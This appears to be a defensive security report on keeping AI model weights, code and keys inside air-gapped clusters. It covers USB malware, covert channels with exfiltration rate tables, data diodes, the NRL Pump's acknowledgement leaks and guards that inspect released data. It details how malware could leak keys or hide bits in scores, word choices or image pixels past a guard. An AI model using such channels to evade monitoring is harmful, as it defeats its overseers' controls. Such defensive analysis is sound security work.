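Ordinary habits make these attacks easier. In October 2026 an Air Force veteran named Henkel described how American pilots had used the same USB drives on classified and unclassified systems while planning missions. According to the interview, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, personnel in Afghanistan also bought drives from local shops, and adversaries began supplying vendors there with infected ones. Henkel warned senior officers, but they did not listen. In 2008 the Agent.BTZ worm infected US Defense Department systems after someone plugged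 an infected drive into a laptop with access to US Central Command.

Attackers are still building such tools. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) analyses a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One program uses removable drives to relay commands and stolen data between connected and isolated computers. Another spreads the infection by hiding the files on a drive and replacing them with malicious shortcuts that have the same names. Park names no air-gapped victim, so the analysis is evidence of intent and capability, but not of a successful crossing. IBM likewise suggests that the operators of SnakeDisk, a group aligned with China, may be trying to reach isolated government systems in Thailand, but reports no case in which they did.

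The size of the stolen files still matters when they leave on a drive. Suppose malware can hide two gigabytes on a drive per trip. The training code, at 10 megabytes, leaves on the first trip. A terabyte of weights takes 500 trips, or about two years at one trip per working day. An insider who knowingly fills a one-terabyte drive needs one trip. Limiting the capacity of approved drives therefore helps protect weights against both malware and insiders, but does almost nothing to protect code.

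### Covert channels in the laboratory

Researchers have also got data out of isolated computers without using a drive. They used covert channels, which send information through something not designed to carry it. *SmartAttack* sorts earlier examples by medium, including radio waves, light, magnetic fields, vibration and heat. Other covert channels use sound.

Unlike van Eck's eavesdropping, all these channels need malware on the isolated machine. An attacker must first get that malware across the gap, perhaps on an infected drive or in a corrupted update, and also needs a receiver within range.

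Guri's radio channel shows the usual trade-off between speed and distance. It carried 100 bits per second over 7 metres without errors, and 1,000 bits per second over 3 metres with 2 to 4 percent of the bits wrong. At 5,000 bits per second and above, the error rate was mostly over 5 percent.

*LaserShark* (Kühnapfel, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) sent data out at 100 kbit/s over 25 metres through the indicator lights of ordinary office devices. It also sent data in at 18.2 kbit/s, which would let an attacker issue new commands, something most covert channels do not allow. The method requires a direct line of sight but works through a glass window. The earlier *LED-it-GO* (2017) reached 4 kbit/s with a hard drive's activity light.

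Sun and colleagues increased the range of radio channels, sending signals up to 87.5 metres to commercial receivers for LoRa, a long-range radio system for sensors and other small devices. Their top speed was 21.6 kbit/s, but not at the maximum range. An attacker might not have to bring a receiver, because LoRa equipment that somebody else has installed nearby could pick up the data and forward it over the internet.

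*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes one of the slower methods, which sent 0.2 to 1 bit per second through changes in USB power. The malware needs administrator rights, and the receiver can be a phone plugged in to charge. Some combinations of computer and device did not work.

The table compares reported rates with the sizes of the three assets. It assumes an uninterrupted transmission with no errors.

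| Channel and medium | Rate | Distance | Key (256 bits) | Code (10 MB) | Weights (1 TB) | Source for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitJabber, radio | 300 kbit/s | under 3 m | under 1 ms | 4.4 minutes | 309 days | Sun and colleagues |
| LaserShark, light | 100 kbit/s | 25 m, line of sight | 3 ms | 13 minutes | 2.5 years | Kühnapfel and colleagues |
| TEMPEST-LoRa, radio | 21.6 kbit/s | less than the 87.5 m maximum | 12 ms | 1 hour | 12 years | Sun and colleagues |
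| LED-it-GO, light | 4 kbit/s | 5 m, line of sight | 64 ms | 5.6 hours | 63 years | Kühnapfel and colleagues |
| RAMBO, radio | 1 kbit/s | 3 m | 0.26 seconds | 22 hours | 254 years | Guri |
| RAMBO, radio | 100 bit/s | 7 m | 2.6 seconds | 9 days | 2,500 years | Guri |
| MOSQUITO, sound | 10 bit/s | 9 m | 26 seconds | 93 days | 25,000 years | Kühnapfel and colleagues |
| SPECTER, USB power | 1 bit/s | line of sight | 4.3 minutes | 2.5 years | 250,000 years | Choi and colleagues |
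| BitWhisper, heat | 8 bits per hour | adjacent computers | 32 hours | 1,100 years | 114 million years | Choi and colleagues |

Even over the two fastest channels, stealing a terabyte of weights would mean keeping a receiver within three metres of the infected machine for ten months, or watching a blinking light from the same spot for two and a half years. These channels therefore pose no practical threat to the weights. The training code is much more exposed, because it could be stolen within a day at the rates in five of the table's nine rows.

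These rates may not be achievable in a data centre. Guri tested three desktop computers and warned that heavy activity elsewhere on a machine could interrupt the signal, and machines in a training cluster are busy most of the time. The Sun team's channel needs a monitor cable, which many servers do not have. Published rates for PowerHammer, which sends data through the mains supply, also differ. Choi and colleagues list up to 1,000 bits per second, while Kühnapfel and colleagues give 200.

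### The key as the target

Encryption keys are short enough for even slow channels to carry. Guri calculated that a 4,096-bit key, 16 times as long as the one in the table, would take about 4 to 42 seconds to transmit. Such short transmissions are also harder for a defender to notice. Someone with a receiver in a bag could collect a key while walking past the room.

Suppose a company keeps its weights inside an air gap and stores an encrypted one-terabyte backup with an outside provider. A thief who breaks into the provider can copy the backup over an ordinary fast connection, but cannot read it without the key. If the key is on a machine inside the gap, the thief only has to get the 256-bit key out, not the weights. The air gap still makes it hard to infect that machine, but the size of the weights no longer protects them. Changing the key after the theft does not help, because the old key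 still decrypts the thief's copy.

### Whether anyone uses covert channels

Some doubt that these channels matter much outside the laboratory. ESET found no actual or suspected use of one in any of the 17 frameworks, and it wants defenders to deal with USB drives before the many theoretical techniques. *Fansmitter* (2016) mentions an alleged case, BadBIOS, malware that researchers claimed in 2013 to have found communicating between isolated laptops by ultrasound. But according to ESET, nobody has published a peer-reviewed analysis of a real attack that used such a channel.

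Security companies discover most malware through reports that their products send back from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. ESET calls this a significant blind spot. It knows three of the 17 frameworks only from the CIA documents that WikiLeaks published, and has never found samples of them in use. It is particularly hard to observe how data leaves isolated systems. When ESET first analysed Ramsay, another of the frameworks, it could not determine how the operators got data out, according to *Entries Tagged "airgaps"* on Schneier on Security. Investigators can also examine a drive that carried malware, but a radio signal leaves nothing once it ends, so the known cases are probably skewed towards USB drives.

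The blind spot makes the lack of sightings weak evidence about the most capable states. The sceptics still have the better argument about priorities, because a USB drive carries far more data than any of these channels and attackers already have tools that use drives. An attacker has little reason to set up a radio receiver outside a building if staff carry drives in and out every day. Covert channels become more attractive once a company has blocked USB drives, so they matter most to the best-protected networks.

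### Countermeasures

Strict control of drives and updates works against every covert channel, because it makes the initial infection harder. Other measures target particular media. Guri lists most of the drawbacks that the table gives for monitoring, jamming and shielding.

| Measure | What it can stop | Drawbacks and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep phones, watches and other receivers away | Short-range channels of every kind | Needs space and searches; some radio signals travel further |
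| Metal enclosure | Radio channels | Cost and maintenance; some magnetic signals get through |
| No windows, covered indicator lights | Light channels | Staff can no longer see a machine's status at a glance |
| No speakers | Some sound channels | Fans and hard drives also make noise |
| Software that watches for unusual memory activity | Radio channels such as RAMBO | Many false alarms and slower machines |
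| Radio monitoring around the room | Radio channels | Many false alarms |
| Jamming, by radio or by random memory activity | Radio channels | Interference, power use and slower machines |

Distance and shielding suit a training cluster better than countermeasures that run on its machines. Generating random memory activity would take capacity from training, and malware with sufficient rights could switch it off. Unusual memory activity is hard to detect on machines that use memory heavily all day. USB events are easier to monitor. Choi and colleagues recommend logging changes in USB power and device state, which should be rare on most servers.

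The company can also change where it keeps the decryption key. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that performs decryption without releasing its main key. Because these modules are too slow to decrypt a terabyte themselves, they commonly release a temporary key for each file, which malware on the receiving machine can steal. Splitting the weights into many separately encrypted pieces barely helps, because a thousand 256-bit keys would take only 43 minutes to send at 100 bits per second. Encrypting the outside backup with a different key that is never loaded on the training machines works better. Malware on those machines then can't steal the backup's key, so a thief has to get the whole terabyte of weights across the gap.

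## Data diodes: hardware that passes data one way

The USB drives that carry updates across an air gap can also carry data out. A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction, and it can replace the drives with a permanent connection. An inward-facing diode lets software and datasets into a protected network and lets nothing out. Unlike a limit on transfer speed, it therefore protects training code as well as it protects weights.

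A firewall cannot replace a data diode. It can control which side opens a connection under TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, but once open, the connection carries data both ways, as Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways* (2025) explains.

### Inside an optical diode

Most diodes that governments trust with secrets use light. In one that faces inward, data passes through five parts:

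1. A sending proxy, a server on the low side, collects the files and prepares them for the crossing.
2. A transmitter turns the electrical signal into flashes of light. It has no working receiver for light from the high side.
3. A single optical fibre carries the light across the boundary.
4. A receiver on the high side turns the light back into an electrical signal. It has no working transmitter.
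5. A receiving proxy checks the data, puts it in order and passes it on to the protected network.

The middle three parts make the link secure, because a photodetector cannot send light back down the fibre. An engineer makes this point in Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure*.

A data diode can use ordinary network equipment, in which each unit has a transmitter and a receiver. A normal link joins two units with two fibres, one for each direction, but a diode omits the fibre from the high side to the low side. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report for Australia's defence research organisation, describes this omission as the essential part of the device. An inspector has to confirm only that no fibre runs from the high side's transmitter to the low side's receiver, and that nobody has replaced the high side's photodetector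 with a component that also emits light. If both are true, no data can return through the diode, even if malware controls the computers at both ends.

Standard equipment must be adjusted to work with a missing fibre. The sending unit usually transmits only while it detects incoming light, so Stevens added a third unit on the low side to supply a steady signal. *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode* describes a similar link that Gleeson and Donovan built at Australia's nuclear research organisation. They had to switch off automatic speed negotiation, which needs replies, and a safety feature that shuts down one-way links as faulty. They also advise powering the extra unit from the sending side, so that it cannot become a second channel.

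Cutting wires in a copper network cable is a poor alternative to a data diode. According to Waterfall Security, modern Ethernet hardware that detects only one pair of wires can start using it in both directions. Gleeson and Donovan add that nobody can tell by looking at a network card whether a given pin only transmits or only receives.

*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a working diode built for about $70 from two fibre converters and a splitter, with electrical tape over the unused transmitter. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, but that price may include proxy servers, software and support, as in the package that Fox Crypto (2022) advertises. The proxies are harder to get right than the diode hardware.

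### Sending without acknowledgements

A TCP connection begins with a three-step exchange in which one computer asks to connect, the other agrees, and the first confirms. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender resends any data that isn't acknowledged. The opening request can cross a diode, but the reply cannot come back, so the sender tries a few more times and gives up without having sent any data.

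The proxies solve this by splitting the connection in two. The sending proxy completes the TCP exchange with the program on its own side, acknowledges the data and stores it. It then sends the data across the diode using UDP, a simpler protocol that requires no prior exchange or acknowledgement. The receiving proxy collects the packets and opens a new TCP connection to the destination. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes the same approach for the protocols that control industrial machinery. Ordinary programs can keep working unchanged, but the acknowledgement they receive shows only that the sending proxy has the data, not that the data has crossed the diode.

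UDP does not guarantee that packets arrive, or arrive in order, so the proxies need their own safeguards. In Stevens's prototype, the sender transmits a short announcement with the item's type, length, destination and serial number, then the item, then a packet to mark the end. Staff on the high side can tell from a gap in the serial numbers that an item is missing. They can pass a list of missing items to the low side, but Stevens warns against doing so electronically, since any return signal could carry secrets.

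Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, divides the data into chunks of 100 packets and sends each chunk twice. Every packet carries a sequence number, so the receiving program can restore the order and fill gaps in the first copy from the second. The last packets contain a checksum of everything sent. If that doesn't match the checksum of the data received, the receiving program reports a failure, but it can't request a new copy.

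Many products also use forward error correction, in which the sender adds repair packets calculated from the data. The receiver can use these to reconstruct missing packets without contacting the sender. The Danish manufacturer Arbit combines this with a checksum on each packet and software that detects lost packets (Arbit, 2022).

### The mathematics of loss

Suppose each packet has a chance p of getting lost, independently of the others. The sender groups packets into blocks of n, of which r are repair packets. With a good code, any n − r packets are enough to rebuild the block, so a block fails only if more than r of its packets go missing:

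**P(block fails) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from r + 1 to n**

Here k is the number of lost packets, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k packets from n.

A terabyte fills about 714 million packets of 1,400 bytes. If one in a thousand is lost (p = 0.001), about 714,000 never arrive. Even one missing packet can make a file of model weights or software unusable. The table shows the effect of repair packets at this loss rate with blocks of 100.

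| Repair packets per block of 100 | Chance that a block fails | Expected failed blocks per terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 680,000 |
| 2 | 0.015% | 1,100 |
| 5 | about 1 in 900 million | 0.008 |
| 10 | about 1 in 8 billion billion | 0.000000000001 |

With ten repair packets per block, the chance of losing any part of the terabyte is about one in a trillion, and the sender transmits 11 percent more data. Sending everything twice would double the traffic, and about 714 packets would still be lost in both transmissions.

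These figures hold only if packets are lost independently, but real losses come in bursts. Story and den Besten sent terabytes through their diode and found that 99.99 percent of lost packets had reached the receiving computer, which discarded them because its buffer, the memory that holds packets until the receiving program reads them, was full. Linux allows 213 kilobytes by default, which a 1 Gbit/s link fills in 1.7 milliseconds. If the program pauses for longer than that, for example to write to a disk, the computer drops every packet that arrives until the program starts reading again.

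Suppose the average loss is still one packet in a thousand, but packets are lost in runs of 50. A one-terabyte transfer with ten repair packets per block would then have about 16,000 such runs. Each run can span at most two blocks, so at least one block loses 25 or more packets, too many for ten repair packets to restore. The expected number of failed blocks rises from almost zero to at least 16,000.

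Story and den Besten's tests show the same weakness. They sent 125 megabytes at a time, 10,000 times for each setting. One open-source program, UDPcast, sent 16 repair packets with every 128 data packets, a slightly higher proportion than in the last row of the table. It failed in up to 39 of the 10,000 transfers, depending on the speed. Another program, lidi, from France's cybersecurity agency, failed in 71 transfers with its default of 2 percent repair data and in none with 50 percent.

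A better remedy is to keep the buffer from filling. A receiving program can use one thread to read packets and another to write them to disk, so that a slow disk does not hold up the reading. Slowing the sender, which Stevens also suggested, does not always help. In one of Story and den Besten's configurations, where a single thread did both jobs, 99.6 percent of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 33 percent at 500 Mbit/s.

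The sender can also spread each block out in time. If it sends the first packet of each of 100 blocks, then the second packet of each, and so on, a run of 50 losses takes no more than one packet from any block. Sending the data twice also protects against a run of losses, if the second copy follows well after the first. With each chunk sent twice, pydiode had no failures in 10,000 transfers at any speed tested. That is strong evidence that a single 125-megabyte transfer will succeed, but a terabyte requires 8,000 such transfers. A true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 could have gone unnoticed in the tests, and it would spoil two or three transfers in every terabyte, so the final checksum is still necessary.

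Long-term reliability is less certain. The Mac computers in Story and den Besten's tests crashed after 35 to 71 hours of continuous sending, but the Linux machines did not. Commercial vendors publish no reliability figures. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* advertises a partial safeguard against equipment failure, a duplicate diode that carries the same data and takes over within six seconds.

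### Inward and outward diodes

The same hardware can protect secrecy or integrity, depending on which way it faces.

| | Inward diode | Outward diode |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted flow | Low side to high side | High side to low side |
| What it blocks | Replies, results and stolen data | Commands, updates and malware |
| What it protects | Secrecy of the high side | Integrity of the high side |
| What it leaves exposed | The high side to malicious files | The high side's secrets to anyone who can send them |
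| Typical use | Bringing internet data into a classified network | Publishing readings from a power plant |

An inward diode enforces the Bell–LaPadula rule against writing down. NATO's product page *SINA OneWay H* gives the example of moving unclassified material gathered from the internet into a SECRET network. In an AI cluster, the diode could feed a package mirror. Researchers inside could not request packages automatically, so the low side would have to send everything they might need, or a person would have to pass on their requests. Replacing the drives with an inward diode would have stopped GoldenJackal's thefts at the embassy in Belarus, as would a ban on outgoing drives.

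An outward diode enforces Biba's integrity rules. Gleeson and Donovan's organisation runs a research reactor near Sydney that supplies neutron beams for experiments. The experimenters need readings from the reactor's control system to correct their calculations, but nobody on their network should be able to send it commands. A diode between the two lets the readings out and blocks all traffic in the other direction. Gleeson and Donovan cite International Atomic Energy Agency guidance that strongly favours letting no data flow into a nuclear facility's most protected systems.

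An AI company could use an outward diode to send logs from a training cluster to a security monitoring system. An intruder who took over the monitoring system could not use it to attack the cluster. However, the diode would not keep secrets in, because it would carry code or weights out of the cluster as fast as an ordinary cable.

Some descriptions of outward diodes are unclear on this point. Waterfall Security describes a European drug manufacturer that publishes production data through its one-way hardware and keeps product recipes inside. The hardware stops outsiders from reaching in for the recipes, but keeping the recipes from going out with the production data depends on a software setting that selects which values to copy. An insider, or malware already in the plant, might change that setting, and the hardware would then send the recipes out.

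### What a certificate covers

Governments often require independent evaluation of a diode under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing security products. Its seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how rigorously a laboratory has examined the maker's claims, not how much protection the product provides. EAL7 requires a mathematical model of the security policy and a formally verified design, requirements that complex products can rarely meet in practice.

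A diode can reach EAL7 because there is so little in it to examine. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) sets out the claims for a Dutch diode certified at EAL7+, meaning EAL7 with two additions. The product is a single box with no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory. The central claim is that information can pass from the sending side to the receiving side but never back.

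The claim holds only under conditions that the buyer has to meet:

- **No other connection.** The two networks may have no link except diodes of this model, all facing the same way.
- **Independent power.** Nobody on the receiving network may control the diode's power supply. Otherwise malware could switch the diode on and off, and the sending side could read the interruptions as a message.
- **A secure room.** The diode must be stored and used under the stricter of the two networks' physical security rules.

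The evaluation also leaves out the proxies and the content of the files. This is a considerable omission because the receiving proxy runs on the high side and has to process whatever the low side sends, so a flaw in its software could let an attacker take control of it. Simpler software is easier to check. Of the programs that Story and den Besten compared, their own has 1,887 lines of code, while lidi has 3,592 and relies on outside packages with another 887,355.

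Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI, 2026) certified an Arbit diode at EAL7 in February 2026, under similar conditions. The manufacturer must hand over the sealed module in person, and the installers must be trained to prevent signal leakage. The certificate expires in February 2031 because methods of attack change. Other countries recognise it only up to EAL4 under a European agreement and up to EAL2 under the worldwide one. According to NATO's *Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE CORE 859*, every installation needs its own security accreditation, whatever certificate the device holds.

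### Diodes and "unidirectional gateways"

Vendors disagree about what to call these products. Waterfall Security sells "unidirectional gateways" and cites NIST's guidance on industrial systems, which defines them as a combination of one-way hardware and software that replicates servers. For example, the software on the sending side logs in to a database and copies new entries across. The software on the other side then updates an identical database, which people can query normally. Waterfall regards a plain diode as an older, more basic product that often needs custom software.

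*Data Diodes and “Unidirectional Gateways”*, published in 2020 by Owl Cyber Defense, a competitor that sells diodes, describes “unidirectional gateway” as a label for products that fall short of the certification standards for true diodes. It also argues that gateways rely on technology originally designed for two-way communication. The point about certification is weaker now, at least for Waterfall, whose WF-500 gateway has a 2023 Dutch Common Criteria certificate, included in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*. The argument about two-way technology would also count against Stevens's design, which uses ordinary two-way units and gets its security from the missing fibre.

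The distinction matters less than either company suggests, because nearly every useful diode needs proxies, and a diode with capable proxies does much of what Waterfall calls a gateway. It matters far more whether hardware enforces the direction, and neither name guarantees that it does. Waterfall warns that some vendors sell software-only "gateways". Isode, a software company, counts a message filter among its types of data diode. Airbus (2025) advertises a "software data diode" that returns status codes to the sender to report success or failure. These codes make faults easier to find, but because some information travels backwards, such a product is not strictly a diode, though it may be a good guard.

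### Government rules

*Diodes*, part of the information security manual issued by New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, sets a minimum standard for any diode that controls a one-way gateway between government networks. If the high side is classified RESTRICTED, the diode needs EAL2 or an evaluation against an approved set of requirements. If the high side is CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, agencies must use a "high assurance" diode, even when the low side has the same classification. A diode between a foreign network and one reserved for New Zealanders must also have at least EAL4.

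The manual also recommends, but does not require, that agencies monitor how much data crosses a diode, because a sudden change may indicate an attack. Monitoring is most useful for outward diodes, and it detects the theft of large files better than small ones. If a cluster normally sends out a gigabyte of logs a day, a terabyte of weights would be a thousand times the usual amount. The training code would add 1 percent to the daily total, which normal variation could easily hide.

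Story and den Besten found frequent references to diodes in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's documents on nuclear plants. The electricity industry's security standards offer an incentive to use one-way hardware: a site protected by it is exempt from 37 requirements, according to Waterfall Security, which has a commercial interest in the matter. Australia's signals directorate strongly encourages high-assurance diodes as components of larger systems, but warns in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* against installing one without other security measures.

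### What a diode leaves open

An inward diode can also carry malicious files. Stevens notes that imported malware could destroy or alter data on the high side, or overload its computers. In a training cluster, it might delete checkpoints or corrupt a model during training. The receiving side can reduce the danger by accepting only packets meant for the diode's own software, scanning files for malware and refusing to run imported programs. A research cluster can hardly refuse to run imported programs, since much of what it imports is software.

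Malware that arrives through a diode can also wait for another way out, such as a laptop brought in from outside or a drive that someone plugs in months later. A network behind an outward diode can still pick up malware from equipment that staff bring in. Gleeson and Donovan demonstrated this with a device hidden inside a computer, and concluded that a diode needs the same careful security culture as an air gap.

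A second link between the two networks defeats the diode, and it is easy to create one by accident. Story and den Besten's test computers had two such links, an Ethernet cable for automating the experiments and a connection to the campus network. Both were harmless in a laboratory, but in a working installation an administrator might add the same kind of cable to manage both proxies from one desk, and data could then bypass the diode in either direction. A shared backup system or log server could have the same effect.

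Many organisations need data to move both ways, so they add a return path. Owl Cyber Defense recommends a pair of diodes facing in opposite directions, with fixed controls on what each may carry, and promises that this is as secure as any gateway. But the pair forms a two-way link, which the conditions of the Fox certificate rule out by requiring all diodes between the two networks to face the same way. Each diode still works as its maker claims, but keeping secrets inside now depends on the controls on what may enter the outward-facing diode.

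## When data must go both ways: return signals, guards and human review

Few research networks can use only an inward diode, because researchers have to publish results, report faults and answer colleagues. But even a return path that carries only receipts can leak an encryption key in under a second.

### The confinement problem

It is very hard to stop a program from leaking data if it is allowed to communicate at all. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. A leak usually leaves no trace, whereas if the program gives wrong answers, the customer can at least show them as evidence.

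Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can write the data to a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. Others use signals that nobody intended as messages. The program can encode data in the amount it bills for its work, if its owner receives a copy of the bill. It can open and close a file in an agreed rhythm, which a second program detects by trying to open the same file. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, which slows down and speeds up other programs in a pattern that one of them records. Other activity on the machine adds noise, but suitable coding gets the message through, however small the effect. Lampson called signals such as the machine's load covert channels, a term that researchers now use more broadly.

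The strictest remedy is to forbid a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson considered this "quite impractical", since a program needs the operating system even to read a disk. A looser rule lets the confined program call other programs if they are trustworthy or confined themselves. The customer must then fix in advance everything the program's owner can observe. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could make the program run at a set pace.

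Enforcing a set pace can waste a lot of computing time. Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Lampson's less wasteful alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. In an AI cluster, the untrustworthy program might be an imported software package, and the counterpart of the bill might be a scheduler page that shows outsiders how long each job ran.

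### What an acknowledgement gives away

A data diode closes the return path, so the sender never learns whether a file arrived. Letting the high side return only acknowledgements would solve this, but they can leak data even if a filter forces them all to have the same wording. The high side still controls when it sends each one, and the timing can carry a message.

Suppose malware on the high side can choose among m delays that the low side can tell apart, and sends r acknowledgements a second. Each one carries up to log₂(m) bits, so:

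**maximum leak = r × log₂(m) bits per second**

With two delays and 1,000 acknowledgements a second, the leak is 1 kbit/s.

Adding more delays to choose from helps the attacker less than the formula suggests, because longer delays reduce r. Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, give the example of acknowledgements that arrive after either 1 or 2 milliseconds. Malware that used both delays equally often would send one bit every 1.5 milliseconds, or 667 bits per second. Using the shorter delay about 62 percent of the time raises this to the maximum of 694 bits per second. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, showed that with any number of delays that are whole multiples of the shortest, the limit is one bit per shortest delay, or 1,000 bits per second here. A low side that could distinguish finer differences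 in timing would receive more.

An intermediate computer does not solve the problem by itself. A store-and-forward gateway saves each message in a buffer, acknowledges it to the low side and delivers it later, so the high side normally cannot influence when the acknowledgement is sent. But if malware on the high side stops accepting messages, the buffer fills up. The gateway can then accept a new message only when the high side takes an old one, so the malware again controls the timing of the acknowledgements.

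Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues at the University of Arizona built such a gateway and, in *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, estimated from their tests that it leaked about 33 bits per second. The rate was low partly because TCP often acknowledges several packets at once, so only about one in four of the deliberately delayed acknowledgements was recognisable as a signal. Their computers had 66 MHz processors, so modern equipment would probably leak faster.

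### The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump

Kang and Moskowitz, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, designed a gateway called the Pump to keep acknowledgements while weakening the channel they create. It handles each message as follows:

1. The low side sends a message to the Pump and keeps a copy until it receives an acknowledgement.
2. The Pump stores the message in its buffer, waits for a random time and sends the acknowledgement.
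3. The Pump delivers the message to the high side, which acknowledges it to the Pump.
4. The Pump notes how long the high side took and updates a moving average of its recent response times. This average sets the typical length of the random waits in step 2.

The moving average keeps the two sides at roughly the same pace. With shorter waits, messages would arrive faster than the high side took them and fill the buffer, while longer waits would leave both sides needlessly idle. Averaging also slows an attacker, because malware has to change its behaviour over many messages to shift the average noticeably.

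The random waits follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. There is deliberately no upper limit. If the waits were capped at, say, 10 milliseconds, the high side could delay an acknowledgement for longer than that, and the low side would know for certain that the delay was a signal.

Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case leak at 1/t bits per second without these measures and 1/(n × t) with them, where t is the shortest acknowledgement time in seconds and n is the number of messages the buffer holds. If t is one millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the worst-case leak falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. The bound assumes that the moving average covers at least n messages.

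The Pump barely slows honest users, because it acknowledges messages about as fast as the high side accepts them. Sending acknowledgements at fixed intervals would also remove the high side's influence over their timing, but Kang and colleagues point out that the interval would have to be long enough for the slowest case. In the Arizona tests, with malware signalling, the Pump moved data 10 to 12 percent more slowly than the plain gateway. An operator who wants more security can make the waits longer as the buffer fills, but this slows transfers further.

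The bound is weak because it comes from an analysis of only three attack strategies. Ogurtsov and colleagues object that other strategies, or combinations of them, might do better. The moving average is a number with many digits that originates on the high side and influences every acknowledgement. Their "Quantized Pump" restricts this flow to a single bit every T seconds, which makes the low-side half of the device speed up or slow down by a fixed step. The leak is then exactly 1/T bits per second, provided the two halves do not influence each other in another way, such as by competing for the same processor.

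This certainty requires buffer memory, because the device responds slowly when the high side stops accepting data. With one bit every 10 seconds, a maximum inflow of 100 kilobytes per second and steps of 10 kilobytes per second, the device needs at most 5.5 megabytes. If the steps stay the same size, the buffer grows roughly with the square of the maximum inflow, so at 1 Gbit/s it would need to be about 7.8 terabytes. Steps of a tenth of the maximum inflow would reduce this to about 7 gigabytes, but the device would then adjust its speed more coarsely.

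The table compares the leaks with the three assets. It assumes a shortest acknowledgement time of one millisecond in the first, second and fourth rows.

| Return path | Leak | Key (256 bits) | Code (10 MB) | Weights (1 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgements, any number of delays | 1,000 bit/s | 0.26 seconds | 22 hours | 254 years |
| Acknowledgements after 1 or 2 ms | 694 bit/s | 0.37 seconds | 32 hours | 365 years |
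| Store-and-forward gateway in the Arizona tests | 33 bit/s | 8 seconds | 28 days | 7,700 years |
| Pump with a buffer of 100 messages | 10 bit/s | 26 seconds | 93 days | 25,000 years |
| Quantized Pump, one bit every 10 seconds | 0.1 bit/s | 43 minutes | 25 years | 2.5 million years |

Acknowledgements therefore don't threaten the weights even without a Pump, and a Quantized Pump makes them nearly useless for stealing code. None of these devices protects a key that malware on the high side can read.

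Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, explain why a channel with a low average rate can still leak a short secret. They describe a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first moment and only noise afterwards. Its capacity, the long-run rate at which it can carry information, is zero, yet it leaks 100 bits. They propose that designers also specify how long a leaked message may be, and how quickly and accurately it may leak.

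Later work on the Pump supports their caution. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012) found in *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* that if the random waits have no upper limit, malware can leak only a finite number of bits, though that could be more than 256. With a limit, it can keep leaking indefinitely at some rate above zero. A working Pump has a limit, since Kang and Moskowitz accepted that in practice they would eventually have to cut off the longest waits.

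Small programming decisions can also create leaks. A TCP receiver announces how much more data it can accept. Ogurtsov and colleagues warn that if a Pump bases this figure on the amount the high side has just acknowledged, it opens a new channel of up to 16 bits per packet. At the roughly 330 packets per second in their tests, that is about 5 kbit/s, far more than the leak the Pump was designed to reduce.

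### How a guard checks data

The Pump returns only acknowledgements, so it cannot publish a result. Publishing one requires a guard, which inspects each item and releases only what a policy allows. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* recommends most of the measures below. Suppose a research group sends its models' test scores from an isolated cluster to the office network every day.

1. **Fixed format.** The guard accepts one kind of record, with a date, a model name, a test name and a score. It blocks everything else by default, including encrypted data that it cannot open.
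2. **Parsing.** The guard reads the record field by field and compares it with a schema, a formal description of what each field may contain. The names must appear on a list, and the score must be a number from 0 to 100 with two decimal places.
3. **Rebuilding.** The guard writes a new record from the values it has verified and discards the original, along with any comments, odd spacing or hidden data.
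4. **Policy check.** The guard confirms that this sender may send this kind of record to this destination, and that the record's sensitivity label permits its release. It also checks that the amount of data is normal.
5. **Release.** The new record leaves through a one-way component. If any step fails, the guard sends nothing.
6. **Log.** The guard records what it released or blocked, and why.

For documents, engineers call the rebuilding step content disarm and reconstruction. The software takes a file apart, including any files embedded in it, removes whatever the file type's specification does not allow and assembles a clean copy. This works well against incoming malware, because malicious code often depends on exact details of a file that rebuilding changes. It is less effective at preventing theft, since the permitted content can itself carry a hidden message.

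Even test scores can carry stolen data out of the network. A score from 0.00 to 100.00 has 10,001 possible values, so malware that controls it can send up to 13.3 bits per score. Rounding to whole numbers halves that. An attacker who wants the scores to look believable can't send as much.

Free text is harder to check because there are many acceptable ways to write the same sentence. If malware can choose between two equally natural words at 100 places in a report, it can hide 100 bits there, and checking the report against a schema cannot reveal which words the researcher would have used. In a digital image, malware can alter the last bit of every colour value without any visible change. The table shows how many items an attacker would need in each case.

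| Item released | Hidden bits per item | For the key | For the code | For the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with two decimals | up to 13.3 | 20 | 6 million | 600 billion |
| Score as a whole number | up to 6.7 | 39 | 12 million | 1.2 trillion |
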